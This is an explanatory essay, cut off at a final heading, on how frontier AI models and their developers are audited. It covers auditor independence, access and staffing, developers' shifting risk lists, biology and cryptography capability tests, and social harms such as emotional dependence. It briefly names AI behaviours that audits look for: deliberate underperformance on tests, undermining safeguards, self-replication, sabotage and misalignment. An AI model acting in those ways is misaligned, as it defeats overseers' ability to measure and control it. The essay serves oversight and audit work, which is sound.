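# Auditing advanced AI: the staff, skills and access auditors need, and how to keep up with new capabilities

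## What an AI audit is and what an auditor needs

An AI audit is a qualified party's systematic, evidence-based assessment of an AI model, or of the company that develops it, against stated claims or standards. The idea comes from older industries. Accountants check companies' books for investors who can't check them themselves, and inspectors do much the same for aircraft and medical devices. AI auditors try to do this for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The field is young, and in September 2026 Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that it still had no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

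"Evaluation" is a broader term than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it, and reserves "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit usually includes several evaluations and verifications, and ends in a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" more broadly, to include exploratory evaluations and routine monitoring.

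Auditors look for dangerous capabilities and sociotechnical risks. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A sociotechnical risk is a risk of harm from how people and institutions use a model, such as emotional dependence or discrimination. Auditors can find dangerous capabilities by giving the model tasks. They can't detect users' growing dependence on a model this way, so they also need studies of users or data on what users do.

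Stein and colleagues also separate audits by what the auditor examines:

- Governance audits examine how the company runs itself. The auditor mostly reads documents, to see whether the developer has a process for identifying risks, thresholds for acting on them, an emergency plan and people with clear responsibility.
- Security audits examine whether an intruder could get at the company's software and data, through the network or through the front door.
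- Model audits examine the AI itself. They range from exam questions, through attempts to provoke bad behaviour, to studies of the model's effects on society.

A good result in one of these does not carry over to the others. A model that refuses every dangerous request can still do harm if someone steals a copy and trains it to stop refusing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the company as a whole, and point out that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it.

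### The three steps, followed through one test

Stein and colleagues divide every audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Different people can do each step, and each step can go wrong in its own way. One example is a virology test in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection is an AI company, and Beam is its first open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it.

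**Developing the method.** The worry is that a model could coach someone through laboratory work with a dangerous virus. Nobody wants to test that directly, so the auditor needs a stand-in. Here virologists wrote and reviewed questions about laboratory methods and about what to do when an experiment fails, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to pick every correct statement and no incorrect one. If Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, Ŝᵢ the set the model picks, and N the number of questions, then

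accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where the bracket counts as 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Near misses earn nothing. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000.

Auditors also need something to compare a score with. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes how researchers obtain human scores on biology tests in this format. Experts who have not seen a question before get 15 to 30 minutes to answer it, using any resource except language models and colleagues. Experts scored 21.1% on the virology questions that need no images.

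**Collecting the evidence.** Reflection dropped the 172 questions that require images, which left 107 of the original 279, and ran Beam through those three times. This work is mostly mechanical, but it still requires care. The testing software told models to give their answer after a template containing a dollar sign, and some models copied the sign, which made the scoring program treat clear answers as missing. Reflection's staff noticed this and removed the sign before scoring. If they had missed it, they would have understated the models' abilities, which in this setting would have made the models look safer.

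Beam scored 52% on only 107 questions, so the margin of error is up to nine or ten points either way. Beam's joint third place among 13 models is therefore weak evidence of its true rank, but its lead over the experts is much too large to be due to chance.

The score can't establish whether Beam is dangerous, because a model may be able to explain why an experiment failed and still be of little use to a novice with no laboratory. Reflection weighed the score alongside other tests and rated the biological risk "Limited", which under its own rules means no material increase in risk relative to comparable open-weight models. That rating depends mostly on the comparison with other models. One rival model tied with Beam and two scored higher, so by this standard Beam adds little risk. If the standard had been whether a model outperforms human virologists, the same 52% would have been cause for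 alarm. Reflection's standard would also allow the whole field to become more dangerous without any single release failing, if every developer compared its new model only with its rivals' models.

The choice of judge matters as well. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, went through the argument with the help of non-public material. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. (This is not the same as finding that the risk was high.)

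### Four things an auditor needs

Stein and colleagues list four attributes of an auditor: independence, resources, competence and access. An audit can fail if the auditor lacks any one of them.

An auditor is independent if it has no conflict of interest, and above all if it does not depend on the company under audit for income or future work. The standard example of a failure of independence is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services, so it risked losing a lot of income if it challenged the company. Stein and colleagues cite the scandal as a case in which financial auditors withheld information. Brundage and colleagues describe a different pressure inside AI companies, where safety teams are pushed to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a launch can happen on time.

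Resources, or capacity, are the staff, money, computing power and time an auditor can use, and how quickly the auditor can redirect them. Reflection's report on Beam shows what happens when a study is too small. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten with Beam's help and ten with that of a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, yet concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Ten users per model are too few to support that conclusion, because even if a model enabled one novice in twenty to write a workable plan, a group of ten would contain no such person more often than not. The trial also had no group working without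 AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped.

Competence means skill and experience in the particular kind of audit. In New York City, a city department enforces Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. In December 2025 the State Comptroller audited the department's work and called the enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews among other things, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the department had found one problem across 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Lack of time may explain part of the gap, but the department did review these companies and missed issues that the second team found.

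Access is how much of the relevant evidence the auditor can get at: the model, its internal workings, documents, usage data, offices and staff. As one example of what goes wrong without it, Stein and colleagues cite oil companies, which had little incentive to share what they learned from their own research on climate change. Outsiders could not judge evidence they had never seen. With AI, the most capable model may be one that only the developer's employees use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that the models write before answering. An auditor with only the public products might have unknowingly tested a weaker model than the one used inside the company.

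Documents alone aren't enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, said that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

These attributes can conflict. Working inside the company would give auditors excellent access, but Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was a recipe for "cultural capture", in which auditors come to see things as their hosts do. Strict independence rules could also make auditors scarce. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, warned in *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) that demand for people who are both qualified and fully independent could exceed supply. Looser rules would bring in more auditors, but their audits might be worse.

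### Four kinds of auditor

Who, then, should do the work? Stein and colleagues distinguish four types.

*Public bodies* are government institutions that audit directly or oversee those who do. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. *Publicly appointed auditors* are firms, universities or civil-society groups that a public body selects. *Auditors chosen by the developer* work under the same arrangement as auditors of company accounts. This arrangement is the closest to what leading US developers accepted in December 2026, when they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). *Internal auditors* are the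 developer's own staff, like the people who tested Beam at Reflection.

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Strong, though politics or hopes of an industry job can weaken it | Slow to expand | Grows if the public cares about the risk; niche skills may be missing | Strong, through legal powers and security clearances |
| Publicly appointed auditor | Fairly strong, unless the auditor also sells the developer other services | Slow, because appointment takes time | Specialists | Depends on security clearance |
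| Auditor chosen by the developer | At risk, because the auditor wants repeat business | Expands quickly with demand | Specialists | Depends on security clearance |
| Internal auditor | Weak | Available at once, but varies with the company's size | Best on the product, weaker on its effects outside | Usually the best |

The table follows Stein and colleagues, who present these as idealised types. They caution that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, often through consulting work. No type is strong in every column, which is a reason to combine them. Anthropic did so on a small scale when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

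### A list that keeps growing

The list of things to check also keeps growing, which makes audits harder. Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that auditors need sufficient and flexible capacity to keep pace with AI progress and hence with "an expanding list of dangerous capabilities and downstream sociotechnical risks". As models improve, they gain new abilities that could do harm, and people put them to new uses with side effects of their own. The auditor needs a method and evidence for each addition to the list, and has to reach a judgement on it. Reflection's assessment of Beam covered biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the virology questions were only one of several tests for biological weapons.

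"Sufficient" and "flexible" are separate requirements. Thirty virologists may be enough for biology but unable to help when the concern becomes models that break into computer networks. A few skilled generalists could move between subjects but be too few to finish work on any of them. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body in a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff. This is a rough estimate from a study of nine oversight regimes, and the study did not directly measure how well the audits worked.

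Software will often handle the growth in evidence collection. Once the virology questions exist, putting them to another model takes little labour. But experts still have to write the questions for a threat that nobody has tested before, and decide what a score of 52% means.

A team hired for a single audit delivers its report and disperses. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust their models and the software around them. By then, nobody may be left to look again. A standing staff can recheck the finding and build tests for the next threat between audits, but its members must be paid even when they are not busy. Stein and colleagues' suggestion for sudden surges in demand is a middle course, in which a public body keeps some spare capacity of its own and a pool of accredited outside experts, with framework agreements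 in place so that it can appoint them quickly.

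## Deciding which capabilities and harms to assess

An auditor must know what to look for before deciding whom to hire or which documents to request. The easiest place to start is the developer's own safety framework, a published document naming the dangers the company will test for and the precautions it will take as its models approach them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and note that these frameworks became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU.

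An auditor who copies the developer's list can hold the company to its own promises, but the company also decided what to leave off. Even the outside reviews that Anthropic plans have this weakness. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reviewers judge whether the company has supplied enough information to assess "the identified risks". They may point out a missing risk, but their listed tasks don't include looking for one.

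### How the lists have changed

The table compares three developers' first lists with later ones. It also includes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Framework | First list | Later list | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy and replication | July 2026: known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development (R&D) | 3 to 4. Added misaligned AI and automated R&D; dropped cyberattacks and replication; split chemical and biological weapons in two, without radiological and nuclear ones |
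| OpenAI | December 2023: CBRN weapons; cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy | April 2025: biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | 4 to 3. Dropped persuasion; narrowed CBRN weapons and autonomy |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: biosecurity; cybersecurity; autonomy; machine-learning R&D | September 2025: CBRN weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; machine-learning R&D; misalignment | 4 to 5. Added manipulation and misalignment; dropped autonomy; widened biosecurity |
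| EU Code of Practice | November 2024 draft: CBRN weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; automated AI R&D; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | July 2025 final text: CBRN weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | 6 to 4. Dropped discrimination as a separate item; merged AI R&D into loss of control |

Anthropic's July 2026 list was still in force in December, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's list may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after its model Astra came close to the highest threshold for cyber capabilities.

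Together, the first lists had 17 entries and the later ones have 16. Four entries are new and one came from a split, while five disappeared and one merged into another. Classifying these changes takes judgement. Anthropic (2023) already included, under autonomy, models that act against their designers' intentions, so one could reasonably treat "misaligned AI" as the old item renamed. That would mean fewer additions and deletions, but the total would stay at 16.

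So the headline lists have not grown, which does not fit the common view, expressed by Stein and colleagues in 2024, that auditors face an ever-expanding list. But in 2025 OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* introduced a second tier of capabilities, called "research categories", which the company wants to understand better before it sets thresholds for them. These are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. If they count, OpenAI's list grew from four to eight.

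Each entry also takes more work to check. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case on misaligned AI consists of eight separate claims and takes up nearly 60 pages before its appendix. To check that one entry, an auditor has to check the evidence for all eight claims. The definitions also change. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, then revised the threshold for automated R&D in April and again in July, and the threshold for novel weapons in May. A finding on one of these thresholds is of little use unless the auditor records which version they applied.

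#### Where the developers disagree

Developers and regulators disagree most clearly about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledged the potential risk in a footnote but did not include it, because the company did not consider it well enough understood. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation a few months later, and the EU kept it throughout. All of them could read much the same public research, so they probably disagree more about the threshold for including a risk than about the facts.

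In 2025 Anthropic kept cyber operations on a watch list and promised to consult experts and run tests. In February 2026 it removed them from the list, along with radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy, and guess that Anthropic had come to think catastrophic harm from these sources was unlikely. Just over six months after the removal, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

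An auditor who took the list of what to assess from Anthropic's policy would have left out cyberattacks, which the company still works hard to prevent. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most cyber work on its generally available models, and three tiers of access for security professionals whom the company has vetted.

Auditors should also read the documents that developers write for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code, and Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. The Code requires developers to look beyond its four named risks for threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This requirement can bring discrimination back onto the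 list of harms to assess, but only if someone looks for it.

### Four categories that cover more ground

Brundage and colleagues begin with the ways in which harm comes about, and want auditors to cover four categories:

- Intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model for a cyberattack.
- Unintended behaviour, where a model harms its user or someone else because it pursues the wrong goal or simply makes mistakes.
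- Information security, including theft of the model or of users' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or a chatbot that facilitates self-harm.

In each category, the auditor measures the company against its own claims and policies, the law and the best practice in the industry.

Nearly everything in the developers' lists belongs under misuse or unintended behaviour. Developers take information security seriously, but mostly to prevent misuse, such as someone stealing the model and building weapons with it. That leaves out theft of users' conversations, which harms people even if the model is harmless. Unintended behaviour is also broader in this scheme than in the frameworks, because it includes ordinary unreliability, such as false medical information.

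Emergent social phenomena are almost absent from the developers' lists, and Anthropic left them out deliberately. In 2023 it limited its policy to large-scale devastation that a model causes directly, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It called broader social processes important but put them out of scope. Its current policy leaves them to the company's usage rules and its research on societal impacts. A company can reasonably divide its work this way, but an outside auditor who uses the catastrophic-risk list and calls the result a full audit has left out a quarter of Brundage and colleagues' categories without disclosing it.

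The four categories are too broad to serve as a work plan, since "misuse" could mean a bioweapon or a forged school essay. They work better as a check on a draft list. If the list has nothing in one category, the auditor should be able to explain why.

### Harms that capability tests can't measure

A capability test works for the virology questions in the audit of Beam because the relevant knowledge, of laboratory methods, is in the model. Emotional dependence develops in a person over weeks or months. A lonely user may gradually stop calling friends over the course of 500 chatbot replies, even if each reply is kind and sensible and would pass a test.

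Other social harms are too rare to turn up in testing. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 ends with the model encouraging self-harm. An auditor who runs 1,000 test conversations has a 99% chance of seeing no such case. But if the public has 100 million conversations with the model every day, about 1,000 of them will end this way. The auditor could find these in usage data, the company's records of how people use the model.

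Usage data can also show how long people talk to a model, at what hours, and whether heavy use is increasing, but they can't show cause. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. The company's records also don't cover what users do after they log off, such as whether they still see friends.

To separate cause from effect, researchers have to follow people over time. They measure loneliness and social contact at the start, ideally assign people at random to use the chatbot more or less, and measure again months later. Such studies have to be large. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who become dependent in the two groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

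n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.84 comes from the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm). To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, researchers need about 3,800 people per group, and more than that at the start, since some will drop out. A one-point rise may sound trivial, but among 100 million users it would be a million people.

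Discrimination requires another kind of evidence. An auditor can usefully test a model by giving it pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. But whether employers reject qualified people from one group more often depends on how they use the model's advice. Employers hold the records of those decisions, and the developer may have none of them.

Studies of people are also slow. By the time researchers have followed users for six months, the developer may have replaced the model. Anthropic (2026) describes the same problem in biology, where it supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The delay matters somewhat less for social harms, because a finding about how people respond to constant flattery, for example, probably applies to the next flattering model too. In the meantime, auditors can use simulated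 conversations to check whether a model urges a lonely user to give up friends, and repeat them for every new version. They should report the results as warning signs, not as measurements of harm.

### A late arrival: weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and lets a computer check who sent a message. The companies say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their methods secret.

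Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. But the companies also supported a faster move to the new standards, and now plan to move in the first half of 2027 themselves, instead of several years from now. Outsiders can't tell from the statement how much danger there is, but an auditor with access to confidential material could check claims like this.

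#### Did the lists cover it?

The risk categories that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU use broadly cover the discovery of a weakness in cryptography, since all three list cybersecurity or cyber offence. The thresholds fit less well. OpenAI's "Critical" level describes a model that can discover new security flaws largely on its own and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems. Tests based on that description would have the model try to break into computers. A model could do poorly on those tests and still be good enough at mathematics to find a weakness in cryptography.

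Anthropic's 2025 watch list had the same slant towards break-ins and malicious software, and it was gone by December 2026. The nearest entry in the current policy is automated R&D in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, and cryptography could well be one of them. However, Anthropic limits its tests for this entry to AI research for now, partly because AI research is easier to assess than other fields. To meet the threshold, a model also has to replace or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams, so a model that helps a few researchers find one serious weakness would fall far short.

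Yet both companies explained in the joint statement that they test their models' cryptographic capabilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time. Their working lists were therefore longer than their published ones. Auditors should ask for the working list, which will include things a company's researchers were curious about but nobody has put into a policy.

#### Who could have assessed it?

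Auditors with only the public products could not have done this, because the models were unreleased. Access alone would not have been enough. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog about earlier findings, explains that some such results are much harder to check than others. If a complete attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code and see whether it works. For subtler results, a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but often only a human expert can confirm that the theorem, as written, means what people think it means.

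A firm of AI generalists might therefore be able to assess the easy cases but not the hard ones. The best candidate is probably a public body that can borrow cryptographers from the intelligence services. It would have the expertise and the clearances, and the companies were already consulting the government about what to disclose. But intelligence services have their own interest in broken cryptography, so an auditor should record who did the checking.

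Generalists could still have helped by finding out when each company made its discovery, how quickly it told the government, which employees can see the findings, and whether the safeguards on its other models would stop a customer from repeating the work. The companies are not publishing the exact timelines, but they could show them to an auditor in confidence.

#### How could an auditor have noticed?

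Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave a public warning on 28 July, just over four months before the joint statement. It reported that the company's researchers had used a model to make substantial advances against cryptographic methods, though none that affected systems in use. The companies date the discoveries they announced later only to "recent months", so the warning may have come before or after them.

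Brundage and colleagues want major changes, such as new releases and serious incidents, to trigger a fresh review. The July publication was neither, so auditors also need to start a review when there is a credible report that a model has produced new expert-level results in a field on which security depends. Somebody on the staff has to read the research in these fields, or pay a few specialists to call when something surprises them. It would also help to interview each developer's researchers every few months about anything unexpected their models have done, because the people who run the experiments will usually know about a new capability long before anyone writes a policy on it.

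The July paper's significance is easier to see in hindsight. AI models now produce many striking results in mathematics, and an auditor who fully investigated each one would have no time for anything else. The paper justified adding cryptography to the list and running a small test, but not, by itself, months of work.

### Adding, ranking and retiring items

Anthropic's 2025 policy contains a workable model for this kind of triage. The company ran a preliminary assessment first, and a full one only if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive a full assessment. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts algorithmic improvements) or six months of accumulated refinements. A senior officer could also order a full assessment at any time. An auditor can adapt this into a four-part procedure.

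The auditor begins with a threat model, a short account of who could cause the harm, how the model would help, and what currently prevents it. Without one, "cyber risk" can mean almost anything, and the auditor will tend to test whatever is easy to score. The auditor then chooses a screening test that costs little and can be repeated for every new model, and decides in advance what result will require a full assessment. Finally, the auditor sets a date by which each capability or harm must be reviewed, even if nothing has happened.

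Two entries might look like this:

| | Weaknesses in cryptography | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A state or criminal group uses a model to find weaknesses that few specialists could find unaided | Users rely on a model for company and withdraw from other people |
| Screening test | Expert-written mathematical problems of known difficulty | Simulated conversations with lonely users, plus a check for growth in very heavy use |
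| Threshold for full assessment | The model solves a problem that took specialists months, or a developer's staff report a new weakness in a method in use | The model encourages withdrawal, or heavy use grows, by more than an agreed amount |
| Review date | Six months, or sooner after a notable published result | Six months, or sooner after a change in the model's personality or memory |

The auditor should be more willing to change the tests than the threshold. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed often and predefined ones could miss emerging risks. The auditor also needs a rule for unclear results. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. This default is sensible for auditors too, since otherwise a developer would benefit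 from evidence too poor to settle the question.

#### Who proposes items, and in what order they come

Anthropic chose its 2025 list with the help of commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters and other AI companies. These are good sources for catastrophic risks, but they are less likely to reveal that teenagers have started using a chatbot as a therapist. An auditor should also hear from doctors, teachers and the offices that handle consumer complaints to learn about uses like this.

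The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI filters capabilities by five conditions, all of which must be met: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. This keeps the list short, but "measurable" is a poor requirement for an auditor, because a danger that nobody can measure yet needs research. Emotional dependence would probably also fail on immediacy. An auditor who used this filter would exclude most social harms before collecting any evidence about them.

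Ranking is a better use for such criteria than exclusion. One simple score is

priority = P × S × D / C

where P is the chance that a model will pose the danger before the next review, S is the severity of the harm, D is the chance that an assessment would change somebody's decision, and C is its cost. The inputs will be guesses. Their main value is that two colleagues who disagree about the order can find out whether they disagree about likelihood, severity or something else. D is easy to forget. If a government laboratory is already testing a danger thoroughly and the developer acts on its results, another audit adds little, however severe the danger. A low score should postpone an item and never delete it, since P is hardest to guess for the newest threats.

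#### When to drop something

Auditors can drop an item if the threat model proves wrong, if better defences have removed the danger, or if another item fully covers it. In 2023 Anthropic said it might relax its safeguards on a model if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. To avoid a race to the bottom, it made an exception for information that had become available through other companies' language models. Auditors should adopt the same exception. Otherwise any developer could get a danger dropped because its competitors' models also pose it, much as Reflection's standard for Beam allows risk to rise as long as everyone's models become more dangerous together.

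An auditor should also be suspicious when an item disappears just as it becomes hard to pass. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later its new policy omitted that threshold and contained only a higher one. The change may have been innocent, since Anthropic argued openly that preset thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. But an auditor with its own list would have kept the old threshold until it had an independent reason to drop it.

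Cryptography will be a good test of the retirement rule. Once most organisations have moved to the post-quantum standards, the weaknesses found in 2026 will matter much less. But the threat model also covers new weaknesses, and a stronger model might find some in the new standards, so the auditor should then keep the item but rewrite its screening test.

### Do long lists spread auditors too thin?

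The case for a short list is that auditors have limited time, and a shallow test can be worse than none if people take it as proof that a model is safe. Anthropic's experience provides some evidence for this. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. The company found that this pace forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over improving their methods, so it extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The problem there was the frequency of evaluations, but a longer list would have had much the same effect because it also adds to the workload.

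The argument for a long list is that auditors don't find what they aren't looking for. The cryptography example supports this less well than it seems to, because the companies found the weaknesses without a published entry for them, thanks to having the staff and the curiosity to look. An outside auditor working under a contract usually has less freedom to explore and depends more on what the list contains.

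Screening makes the choice less stark. Suppose a team has 24 person-months for a round of audits (a person-month is the work one full-time person does in a month), a full assessment takes six and a screening test takes half of one. The team could fully assess a list of four items. Screening a list of 12 would take six person-months and leave enough for three full assessments. The team would give up one full assessment to cover eight more items, which seems worthwhile as long as the screening tests work.

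Screening tests don't always work. In biology, Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests that are quick to run, so those tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Once models routinely pass a screening test, it sends every new model to full assessment. If this happens for six of the 12 items, the team needs 42 person-months and has 24. The objection to long lists is then correct, and it will become stronger as each test gets more expensive.

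Cutting the list back to four items would reduce the workload to 24 person-months, but the auditor would no longer get information about the other dangers. It is better to keep them on the list, do the full assessments in order of priority, and name in the published report every item that nobody had time to assess. A developer or a government can then decide whether to pay for the missing work, and readers won't assume that an untested danger has been ruled out.

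## Estimating how many auditors are needed

The team that had 24 person-months for 42 person-months of work could also have asked for more people, but to know how many, it would have needed to know how much labour a year of audits takes. Stein and colleagues estimated this by two methods and concluded that hundreds of staff are needed. Their estimate assumes that the risks from AI remain as serious and uncertain as they now appear, and that a few companies continue to dominate the market.

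Stein and colleagues' top-down estimate scales the number of auditors in other industries to the size of the AI industry. Their bottom-up estimate lists the tasks in an audit of one model and adds up the labour they require. Both are in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time person or of several part-time people whose hours add up to the same. Stein and colleagues call their figures "only a first, simplistic estimate", which is fair. But they published their workings, so anyone can redo the sums and see which assumptions matter.

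### The top-down estimate

The calculation is short:

auditors needed = (regulator's audit staff ÷ industry revenue) × AI revenue

For AI revenue they used $25 billion, the data company Statista's 2024 figure for generative AI in the United States.

The staff numbers involve a lot of guesswork. The Federal Aviation Administration's workforce plan lists people by office, and each office does several jobs, so Stein and colleagues assumed that an office's staff are split equally among its jobs. They counted a third of the 5,140 people in the Flight Standards office as working on certification, inspection and enforcement, then subtracted a fifth of that group to exclude enforcement, which left 1,370. For aircraft certification, which has 1,354 people, they counted two tasks out of six. This added 452 people, for a total of 1,822. Dividing that by $63 billion in aircraft revenue gives about 29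 auditors per billion dollars, which scales to about 720 auditors for AI.

The estimate based on medical devices counts 64% of the 1,887 employees at the relevant centre of the Food and Drug Administration, because the office that evaluates products has about that share of the centre's leadership. This gives 1,207 people for an industry with $185 billion in revenue. The same ratio of staff to revenue gives about 160 people for AI.

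| What the US regulator oversees | Audit staff (FTE) | Revenue ($ billion) | FTE per $ billion | Scaled to $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 0.36 | 66.67 as published; 100 recalculated | 1,667; 2,500 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 63 | 28.92 | 723 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 11 | 0.81 | 13.58 | 340 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 184.6 | 6.54 | 164 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 9.7 | 0.24 as published; 0.82 recalculated | 6; 21 |
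| Credit ratings | 30 | 160.8 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Company accounts | 2 | 145 | 0.01 | Under 1 |

The estimates range from less than one auditor to well over a thousand, depending almost entirely on which industry AI resembles. Stein and colleagues found that regulators do more of the auditing themselves where criticality is high, that is, where the risks are severe and uncertain, the information is sensitive and claims are costly to verify. They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on these and a few other conditions, such as how much a small number of companies dominate the market. Credit ratings averaged 1.5, power grids 1.86, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. For AI they gave a range of 1.7 to 2.86, which suggests that it might need relatively few public auditors or more than any other industry in the table.

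### Checking the rows

The nuclear row contains an arithmetic error. Thirty-six FTE divided by $0.36 billion is 100 FTE per billion dollars, not 66.67. At that rate, AI would need 2,500 auditors, more than the 1,250 to 2,000 that Stein and colleagues give for this row. They reached 36 by adding three programmes of 12 people each: support for cybersecurity, checks on whether staff are fit for duty, and mock attacks on the plants. Two programmes would make 24 people, and 24 ÷ 0.36 is 66.67, so perhaps they counted two programmes in one draft and three in another.

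The choice of revenue figure affects the estimate much more than this slip does. The $0.36 billion is a rough guess at what American nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, but for AI, Stein and colleagues used the revenue of the whole industry. The matching figure for nuclear power would be electricity sales. American reactors generate a little under 800 million megawatt-hours a year, which would sell for about $31 billion at an assumed price of $40 each. With that figure, the row scales to 29 auditors for AI instead of 1,667. The power-grid row has the same problem.

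The aviation row has a milder version of this problem. It counts Flight Standards staff, who mostly oversee airlines, pilots and repair shops, but the $63 billion covers only aircraft. If we count only the 452 people in aircraft certification, the ratio drops from 29 to about 7 people per billion dollars, and the estimate for AI drops from 720 to 180.

The row for company accounts, by contrast, undercounts staff. It includes only two people at the Securities and Exchange Commission who deal with the board that inspects accounting firms, and omits the board's own staff, who number in the hundreds. The radio row divides the number of American staff by global revenue, but correcting this makes no practical difference.

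After these corrections, the two regimes in which officials examine a complicated product themselves, aircraft certification and medical devices, both suggest between 160 and 180 auditors, which only just counts as "hundreds". This is probably too low for AI, because Stein and colleagues lacked data on the staff who develop audit methods and counted only those who collect and judge evidence. AI auditors often have to invent a test before they can run it, whereas aircraft inspectors can use methods developed decades ago.

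### Why revenue is a poor guide

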